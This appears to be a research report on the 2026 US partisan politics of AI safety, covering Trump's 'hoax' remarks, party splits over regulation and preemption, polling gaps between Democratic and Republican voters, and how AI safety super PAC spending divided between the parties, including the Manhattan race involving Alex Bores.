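Trump responded on September 14 by calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called another hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

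Trump had opposed regulation for years, but this time he told his supporters that AI risk was something the other side believed in. That is a much stronger party cue than a disagreement about broadband money. It also fits Lee's explanation of why presidents divide Congress. Basu argues that Trump had come to see the AI boom, with its new data centers and rising stock prices, as his own achievement. If voters also see it as his, Democrats gain by pointing out its dangers and Republicans by denying them.

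Yet John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, publicly disagreed with Trump the same day, saying of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later he said the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Hawley and Blumenthal, still working together after three years, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

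None of this led to a law before the midterms. By mid-September the chance to act before then was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). At the end of the month Trump hosted AI executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026).

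Trump's own position then softened a little. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

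These statements are compatible if Trump would accept light rules but not strict ones. They may also just have been meant for different audiences. Either way, the softer statements make it easier for Republicans in Congress to support some kind of safety bill without openly defying him.

### Democrats take up the issue

Democrats were also slow to take on the AI industry as a party. In mid-September, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party's politicians were willing to act on the public's mistrust of AI companies. That was too sweeping, because many Democratic candidates had been campaigning on AI regulation since at least February, but it was a fairer description of Democratic leaders.

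Democrats who might run for president in 2028 talked about technology more in 2026. The research firm Upswing studied 21 of them, including Newsom, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, using nearly 30,000 posts on X from 38 accounts and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office. Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January 1 and October 15, 2026, and mentions in press releases nearly tripled. Technology became the second most common topic in the releases, after jobs and the economy.

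The count has several weaknesses as evidence of a Democratic shift on AI safety:

- It measured mentions, not positions. A post that praised an AI company could count as much as one that attacked it.
- It covered technology in general. The press releases most often discussed data centers and banning phones in schools, neither of which has much to do with catastrophic risk.
- It had no Republican comparison group. The September warnings probably made politicians in both parties talk about AI more.
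- Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of technology and would like Democrats to see it as a winning issue.

A fourfold rise is still too large to dismiss, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. House Democrats drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies whose investments go bad, and others proposed rules on transparency and "kill switches" for AI models.

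In November, Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, Franzen reported. From January, they will choose which bills reach the floor and be able to order executives to testify. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to chair the House committee that handles most technology bills, promised a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech". One new member, Manny Rutinel, helped write Colorado's 2024 AI law, which mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring.

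Bracy also describes a split among the Democrats who will be in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the party, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to curb the development of superintelligence and halt new data centers. Scott Peters, a moderate from San Diego, called the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Peters was one of the eight Democrats in Congress who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, so the split continues the disagreement over California's bill on a larger scale.

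The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong safety law in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He expected it to go further than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Democrats then looked likely to hold as many as 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes.

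Overriding a veto would be much harder because it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even on the most optimistic count, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could persuade Trump to sign a bill he would once have rejected. Trump's November 19 remark makes that less likely, at least for anything as strict as government approval of new models.

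### Different issues, different alliances

The arguments above mostly concern catastrophic risk and preemption. On other AI issues the parties divide differently.

Child safety has brought the two parties closest together. Attorneys general from both parties sued Meta, claiming that features of its products addict children, and by August 2026 the company had settled the case by promising new safety tools. Weigel (2026) noted in *The year tech started losing* that Blackburn, then running for governor of Tennessee, and Hochul both wanted to keep phones out of classrooms. Republicans who defend state AI laws often cite child protection as a reason. Child safety is therefore a useful starting point for a bipartisan bill, though such a bill might do nothing about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

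Data centers divide national and local politicians within each party. Trump wants them built quickly, but local Republicans have won votes by opposing them. In November, voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Politicians in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states have proposed bans, but as of late October only New York had passed a statewide moratorium. Many other Democrats have preferred to make companies pay for the electricity their data centers use.

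Neither party has a detailed plan for jobs lost to AI. Blumenthal said at the 2023 hearing that his "nightmare" was massive unemployment, but his framework with Hawley did not directly address it. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed making companies report layoffs caused by AI. This would produce better data on job losses but would not address the losses themselves. On the other side, Sacks has warned that reversing investment in AI could cause a recession, which would also eliminate jobs.

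Republicans disagree about selling AI chips to China. Biden restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and many Republicans supported the restrictions. In October 2025 the Senate passed a measure from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren that would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the final defense bill. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed. Some Republicans who support chip limits want the US to win an AI race with China, not to slow AI down.

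| Issue | Democrats | Trump and his allies | Republican dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Many favor safety rules; Sanders and Casar would curb superintelligence | Trump called the danger a hoax, then accepted some guardrails in principle | Hawley backs licensing; Thune is open to rules for the most advanced models |
| Preemption | Oppose it without strong federal rules | Want federal policy to override most state AI laws | DeSantis defends state laws; Blackburn wanted federal protections first |
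| Child safety | Favor more protection | Trump's order would let states keep such laws | Favor more protection |
| Data centers | Progressives want a moratorium; others want companies to pay for power | Want fast construction | Some support local limits |
| Jobs | Warner wants companies to report AI layoffs | Argue that AI investment supports growth | Hawley is working with Warner |
| Chip exports | Warren wants American buyers served first | Trump allowed some more powerful chips to go to China | Banks is working with Warren |

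### The split inside the Republican Party

Republican leaders disagree with one another more sharply than Democratic leaders do. In each row of the table, at least one prominent Republican is closer to Democrats than to Trump. It is harder to find a prominent Democrat who is closer to Trump than to other Democrats. Moderates such as Peters want lighter rules than Sanders does, but they don't usually call the risks a hoax or defend preempting state laws without federal rules to replace them.

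Republican dissenters have been much better at blocking AI legislation than at passing their own. The moratorium failed in 2025 because enough of them joined the Democrats, and Congress still hasn't preempted state AI laws. Hawley has wanted federal rules since 2023, but his party's leaders controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026 and never brought a major AI safety bill to a final vote. As long as those leaders decided what reached the floor, the party's position in practice was close to Trump's, whatever individual members thought.

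Less of the Republican dissent concerns catastrophic risk than the table might suggest. Blackburn and DeSantis have mainly talked about children, privacy and local costs. Roe's count of members who were clearly or mostly worried about AI safety included only two Republicans. Thune's support for guardrails is important because of his position, but he has not committed to a particular law.

The parties' national leaders have begun to divide over catastrophic risk, and Trump's attack in September made the division much clearer. Preemption, which has produced the most important votes so far, divides Trump from other Republicans more sharply than it divides the parties. Republicans are also more divided over data centers and chip exports than they would be in a simple party contest. An AI safety donor will find more Republicans to support by asking about state laws or children than about extinction,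 but those Republicans may want a different bill than the donor does.

The Democratic majorities will make these positions easier to measure. In September, Thune and his colleagues could praise guardrails without having to vote on them. If Democrats bring a testing bill to the Senate floor in 2027, the number of Republicans who vote for it will be better evidence of their positions than their statements so far.

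## How far apart are Republican and Democratic voters on AI?

In polls from 2025 and 2026, the gap between Democratic and Republican voters on AI ranges from 1 to 68 percentage points. It is usually small when pollsters ask whether AI is worrying, larger when they ask about regulation, and largest when the question names Trump.

The best repeated questions come from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of interviews, mostly with the same people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research group at the University of Chicago. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for *The Economist* in the spring. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (prorevnews, 2026) gives Pew's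 figures. Two Reuters/Ipsos polls appear in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household* (2026) and 商傳媒's Chinese-language *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

The table also includes *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive pollster Navigator Research, and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey with no named sponsor.

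| Answer | Poll | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | Adults | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | Adults | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| Prioritize safety over innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 80 | 73 | 7 |
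| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator, October 2026 | Adults | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Worried about AI taking a job in the household | Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 4,531 adults | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| Support stricter government regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Registered voters | 80 | 61 | 19 |
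| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Support limits on building data centers | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Registered voters | 69 | 43 | 26 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 86 | 18 | 68 |

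Small differences between these gaps mean little. Each party is only part of the sample, which widens the margin of error to about 7 points for the gap on Annenberg's regulation question. Pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew and Annenberg, for example, count independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

Apart from the question about Trump, the partisan gaps on AI are far smaller than those on climate change, which ranged from 54 to 68 points on Gallup's four questions in March 2026. The two most comparable questions are probably Annenberg's on AI's impact on the country, with a gap of 5 points, and Gallup's on whether warming will seriously threaten people's way of life, with a gap of 56. But the gaps on regulating AI, at 13 to 22 points, are about as wide as Gallup's climate gaps in 2001, which were 12 to 21 points. Gaps of this size can therefore grow a great deal,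 though they won't necessarily do so.

Most people in each party want more regulation of AI. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at Annenberg, said in a statement that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the minority who are satisfied with current regulation, or want less, is large among Republicans and small among Democrats. A Republican candidate who opposes new rules therefore has many more like-minded primary voters to appeal to than a Democratic one does.

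### Why the question matters so much

Republican and Democratic voters disagree more about what the government should do about AI than about whether AI will do harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to expect AI to harm the country, but much less likely to say the government had done too little about it.

The partisan gap also depends on the type of harm. Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to damage privacy, 9 points more likely to expect it to damage children's safety online, and 21 points more likely to expect it to damage the environment. People seem to apply their existing views about the environment to AI, so a safety campaign that relies on anger about data centers could bring some of the partisan divide over climate into AI safety.

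Republicans seem to treat AI as an exception to their usual dislike of regulation. *National AI Toplines* (2025), an online poll of 2,257 likely voters for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked respondents what worried them more about government regulation. The parties were 9 points apart on the leading answer about AI and 34 points apart on the leading answer about business in general. Distrust of technology companies may help explain this. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that such distrust crosses party lines. If Republicans saw AI rules as ordinary business regulation, their support would probably fall.

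The partisan pattern is less obvious on questions about federal power, because people's answers depend on who is running the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. CBS News found that most Democrats doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 36 percent of voters had confidence in federal regulation of AI, compared with 57 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Many Democrats evidently want stronger rules but don't trust the Trump administration to write them.

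Voters are also less divided than politicians over preemption. In Annenberg's first round, 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. Only 15 percent of each party chose the states, and the rest were unsure. These answers give little sign that Republican voters prefer state regulation on principle, though people who want federal leadership don't necessarily want to cancel state laws.

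*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to competing with China and growing the economy, though similar majorities of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, September 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize the American lead in AI. In that poll, 63 percent of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents overall were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind.

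That split seems hard to reconcile with a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken the same month. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 73 percent of 1,277 adults thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23 percent thought the reverse. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters favored careful development over speed to stay ahead of countries like China. The difference may be that Politico's question stated the downside of caution. Opponents of a safety law would do the same in their ads, so the Reuters/Ipsos and Fox News polls probably overstate how much support would survive a campaign.

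### Changes since 2022

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Republican and Democratic officials also had similar expectations about most risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation.

The gap on whether government should regulate AI then halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and officials also became much more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. The party figures are rough because the samples were small, but the Republicans' increase was large. This suggests that a visible change in the technology can move people in both parties toward regulation,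 at least when their leaders haven't yet told them to oppose it.

Pew's polls of the public found Republicans more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI from 2021 until June 2025, when the parties were 1 point apart. The change of president may explain some of this shift, since the daily surveys discussed earlier also found Republicans warming to AI development after they won the 2024 election. The parties may therefore have been switching positions rather than reaching a lasting agreement, as they were on global warming in 1997, when Gallup also found a 1-point gap.

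While their leaders argued, voters in both parties moved in the same direction between Annenberg's first survey round, in February and March 2026, and its second, in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans, so the gap barely changed, from 24 to 22 points. Opposition to local data centers grew much faster, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

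Neither round can show whether opinion changed after September 14, when Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. The AP-NORC poll began ten days later and found a 22-point gap on the speed of AI development, compared with the 5 points YouGov had found on a similar question in the spring. Most of the difference comes from Republicans, 66 percent of whom said "too quickly" in YouGov's poll and 54 percent in AP-NORC's. This drop is consistent with Republicans following Trump, but it is only suggestive because the two organizations recruit and question people differently.

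Support for regulation held up on other repeated questions. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64 percent of likely voters in September said the government needs to regulate AI, up from 61 percent in March. If many Republicans turned against regulation after Trump's post, at least as many other voters must have moved toward it.

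### Polls that advocates pay for

Groups that want AI safeguards have commissioned polls for years. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) described a YouGov survey commissioned in August 2023 by the AI Policy Institute, then a new think tank. Majorities in both parties worried about AI's risks, and voters favored a federal agency to regulate AI by 56 to 14 percent. The institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 55 percent of voters in contested Senate races were concerned about AI's risks and 19 percent were excited about its growth.

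Advocates can choose wording that suits them and withhold disappointing results. Demand Progress' poll has this weakness, and Navigator's progressive politics are some reason to treat its poll with caution too. But on regulation, at least, polls with different sponsors found similar views among Republicans. The share who wanted more or stricter regulation was 61 percent in both Navigator's poll and the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, and 58 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little.

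### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls on issue trust appear to contradict one another. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans more on AI by 42 to 40 percent. AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats, and Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) then had Democrats ahead by 13 points.

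Part of the confusion comes from the answers that pollsters offer. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters (The Washington Times, 2026) and let them say that neither party was better or that the two were about the same. Most chose one of those answers (NBC News, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). Nearly everyone picked a party in the poll that Fox News (2026) published in the spring. Quinnipiac accepted "no difference" as an answer only if respondents volunteered it.

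The last column of the table removes much of this effect by counting only people who chose a party.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February 27–March 3 | 19 | 20 | 33 neither, 24 about the same | 49% |
| Fox News, April 17–20 | 51 | 46 | About 3 | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | 40 | 42 | About 18 | 49% |
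| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 23 | 21 | 39 neither, nearly 20 both equally | 52% |
| Quinnipiac, published September 29 | 42 | 29 | 13 no difference, 16 no opinion | 59% |

Four of the five polls are within 4 points of one another and show the parties roughly even on AI. The exception is Quinnipiac's, which shows a Democratic lead. That lead may have little to do with AI, because the same voters preferred a Democratic House by 51 to 39 percent, and many of them may have named the party they already planned to vote for. This explanation doesn't fit the Times/Siena result, since voters in that poll preferred Democrats on every other issue.

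Trump's post could explain part of the change, because the Times published its poll the day after the post and Quinnipiac published its own two weeks later. But AP-NORC also interviewed people in late September and found almost no Democratic lead. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten of each trusted neither. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC survey, called the issue "up for grabs", which still seems right.

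The Times/Siena result also shows why the party voters trust on an issue is a poor guide to what they want. Republicans led by 14 points among men and trailed by 32 among people under 30. One voter might trust Republicans to get AI built quickly, while another might trust them to protect children from it.

### How firmly voters hold these views

Few voters choose candidates because of AI. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2 percent named it as the country's biggest issue and another 2 percent as the second biggest. Boudreau (2026) found in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that the share naming AI as a policy priority more than doubled between December and September, but only to 16 percent.

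An issue can become polarized even if few voters consider it a priority. Gun rights, abortion and the environment are some of the most partisan issues in the country, but in the Puck poll only 2 percent of respondents chose gun rights as their first or second priority, 2 percent chose abortion, and 6 percent chose the environment. Voters who rarely think about an issue can still learn which side their party is on.

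Their opinions about AI aren't random, though. Annenberg measured the correlation between people's answers in its two rounds, about four months apart. A correlation of 0 would mean the first answers were no help in predicting the second, and 1 would mean they predicted them perfectly. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI, which they should find easier to report. Many voters thus have a general attitude toward AI that lasts at least a few months, but these results don't show whether it would withstand a sustained campaign by their own party.

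Republicans seem especially undecided about Trump's handling of AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of them approved of his overall performance, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent weren't sure. If all the unsure Republicans came to approve, his AI rating within the party would be slightly higher than his overall rating. These unsure voters could most easily follow a cue from him or be persuaded by a safety campaign.

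The Republican majorities for regulation are small enough that they could reverse. The 61 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would fall to 50 percent if fewer than one in five of those supporters changed their minds. The experiments with party labels suggest that the labels can move opinion that much, though they measured shifts on a scale rather than the number of people who switched sides.

Trump's hoax post was a very strong cue, but so far it has not turned Republican voters against safeguards. The *Trump and AI* survey began the day after the post, and 73 percent of its Republican respondents put safety ahead of innovation. Some may not have seen the post yet, and one post is much weaker than years of repetition by a whole party. But three weeks later, in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans still said Trump's administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough.

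## How was AI safety money divided between the parties in the 2026 elections?

The Public First network, the largest channel for AI safety money in 2026, spent about $16 million to help Democrats running for Congress and about $7 million to help Republicans. But it spent more than $13 million of the Democratic money on one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost a primary in Manhattan. In all other races combined, the network spent more than twice as much on Republicans as on Democrats. Employees of AI companies gave much smaller sums directly to candidates and heavily favored Democrats.

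### The network and its donors

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs the network's Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs its Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. The network's third super PAC, Public First, can support candidates in either party, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

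A network with separate arms can send each party's voters a message from a group that seems to be on their side. Leading the Future has the same design. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found that AI groups' ads could contradict one another. An ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm said voters could trust the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another ad promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

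Donors can also choose which party to help, or help both. Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to each of Public First's party arms.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group can't use them to influence any candidate's election. The headline of Birnbaum's February article, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, gave a different impression. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for work the group would have done anyway, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

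Those other donors are mostly anonymous. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million must have come from elsewhere. Anthropic's July gift would bring the total to around $100 million. On these figures, the company provided about 40 percent of the money, although Citation Needed describes the network as funded mainly by Anthropic.

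Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Defending Our Values PAC (2026) reported raising $5.3 million between January and early June, about nine-tenths of it from Public First Action. The public therefore can't tell who paid for most of the network's support for Republicans.

More is known about the donors to the super PAC that can support either party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million in May. Five Anthropic employees added about $2.2 million between June 8 and June 22, the day before the New York primary. The super PAC then helped fund Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily on Bores, according to Mission Local.

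Only about $24 million of the network's money appears in federal filings as spending for or against candidates. The network may have spent the rest on staff, lobbying, state races or issue ads, or may not have spent it yet. Nobody has published a breakdown of that money by party.

### The party split

The table shows how the two networks divided their campaign spending, in millions of dollars. The Public First figures come from Citation Needed, with about $600,000 added for the network's later spending against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. The Leading the Future figures come from Citation Needed's *Networks* and run only to July.

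| Spending ($ million) | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 15.6 | 0 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Public First, without New York's 12th District | 2.4 | 0 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Leading the Future, to July | 7.2 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Leading the Future, to July, without New York's 12th District | 7.2 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |

About $0.8 million of Public First's spending against Republicans went to primaries, where it helped other Republicans. The $0.6 million against Evans was spent in a general election, where it helped a Democrat. In total, the network spent $16.2 million (15.6 + 0.6) to help Democrats and $7.3 million (6.5 + 0.8) to help Republicans, so 69 percent of the money was spent to help Democrats. Excluding New York's 12th District, that share was 29 percent, or $3.0 million of $10.3 million.

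By number of candidates, the network also leaned Republican. At least seven of the 12 candidates it supported were Republicans.

The tilt toward Democrats appeared within a few weeks. In a June count by Citation Needed, 54 percent of Public First's spending had supported Democrats and 42 percent Republicans. Support for Democrats then rose from $5.9 million to $15.6 million around the time of the New York primary, while support for Republicans barely changed. This brought the Democratic share to 75 percent by July. The network then spent about $2.5 million more in Republican primaries and little on Democrats until it opposed Evans.

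Almost all of this money went to primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. They were mostly trying to influence who won each party's nomination, not which party won the seat. A Republican leader could reasonably object to the spending against Evans, which helped Democrats take a Republican seat. It is harder to argue that $13 million for a Democrat in Manhattan, which reliably elects Democrats, hurt the Republican Party.

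Outside New York, the safety network favored Republicans more than the industry network did. Through July, 44 percent of the money Leading the Future spent supporting candidates went to Democrats. It had at first split its money evenly, giving each of its party arms $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By October it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, Curi reported.

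Leading the Future's Republican share probably rose after July, since its largest general election effort was for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The federal totals also leave out some of its support for Republicans. According to WYSU (2026), the network funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. Greg and Anna Brockman, two of the network's main donors, also gave millions to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Those donations aren't strictly AI spending, but they could still affect how the parties see the industry.

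### Other groups

Public First accounts for about half of the $48 million in AI safety money that Curi reported in October. That total also included Guardrails Alliance, which wants Democrats to take up the issue and had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, focuses mainly on AI regulation.

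Safety groups other than Public First have mostly helped Democrats. You Can Push Back spent $977,000 on Democrat Manny Rutinel's primary campaign to challenge Evans, according to White, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against a Republican in North Carolina. These groups also spent several million dollars on Bores. Adding their spending to Public First's raises the Democratic share from 69 to about 76 percent if New York's 12th District is included, and from 29 to about 39 percent if it isn't. Republicans therefore still got more outside that district, though by a smaller margin.

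That calculation covers about $31 million, roughly two-thirds of Curi's total. The other third includes donations by individuals and more spending by Guardrails Alliance, so it probably leaned Democratic. But money that helps individual Democrats may not help their party. Guardrails Alliance has also opposed some Democrats, and others in the party told the group that this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

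Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates. This is hard to count as safety money, because an ad it ran in Kansas promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit".

### New York's 12th District

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores, one of several Democrats running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, because of his work on New York's RAISE Act. The network spent a little over $8 million against him, and groups that favor AI safeguards spent more than twice that to support him.

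News reports give very different totals for this race because they count different groups:

- **About $12 million to $15 million** is what Public First alone spent on Bores. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put it at roughly $12 million that week, Citation Needed has $13.2 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, has about $15 million. Using the highest figure would raise the Democratic share of Public First's spending only from 69 to 71 percent.
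- **About $18 million to $19 million** is what all the safety groups together spent on him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, uses $19 million.
- **$21.3 million** is Sledge's total for the two networks, for and against Bores. It matches Citation Needed's $13.2 million plus Leading the Future's $8.1 million.
- **$27 million** is Rogelberg's total for both sides, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against.

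Dream NYC, one of the smaller groups, received $790,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher, and $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works at OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher.

Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second among five candidates. On election night Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you". But he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Unlike Bores, he also supports a moratorium on data centers. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

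Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the safety lobby, because it had shown how much money the lobby could raise. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that favors AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, said, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." The backlash may explain Bores's gains, but so may the $19 million of advertising that supported him, and one race isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

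Leading the Future hardly celebrated either, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. If the $8 million was meant to frighten other politicians, the response may have weakened the threat, because a candidate who writes a safety law can now expect help as well as attacks.

Public First's opponents drew it into this race by picking Bores as an example, and safety donors felt they had to defend him. If Leading the Future had picked a Republican legislator, Public First's totals for each party might have looked very different. But the best-known state laws on advanced AI come from Democratic states, so the industry's most obvious targets were Democrats.

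### The Republicans Public First supported

Public First spread its Republican money over more races, spending no more than about $1.6 million on any one of them.

| Candidate | Race | Public First's support |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas, 35th District | $1.5 million |
| Celeste Maloy | Utah, 3rd District | $999,000 |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 |
| Scott Singer | Florida, 25th District | $857,000, plus $740,000 against Daniel Franzese |
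| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma, Senate | $808,000 |
| Alex Mealer | Texas, 9th District | $647,000, plus $98,000 against Briscoe Cain |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 |

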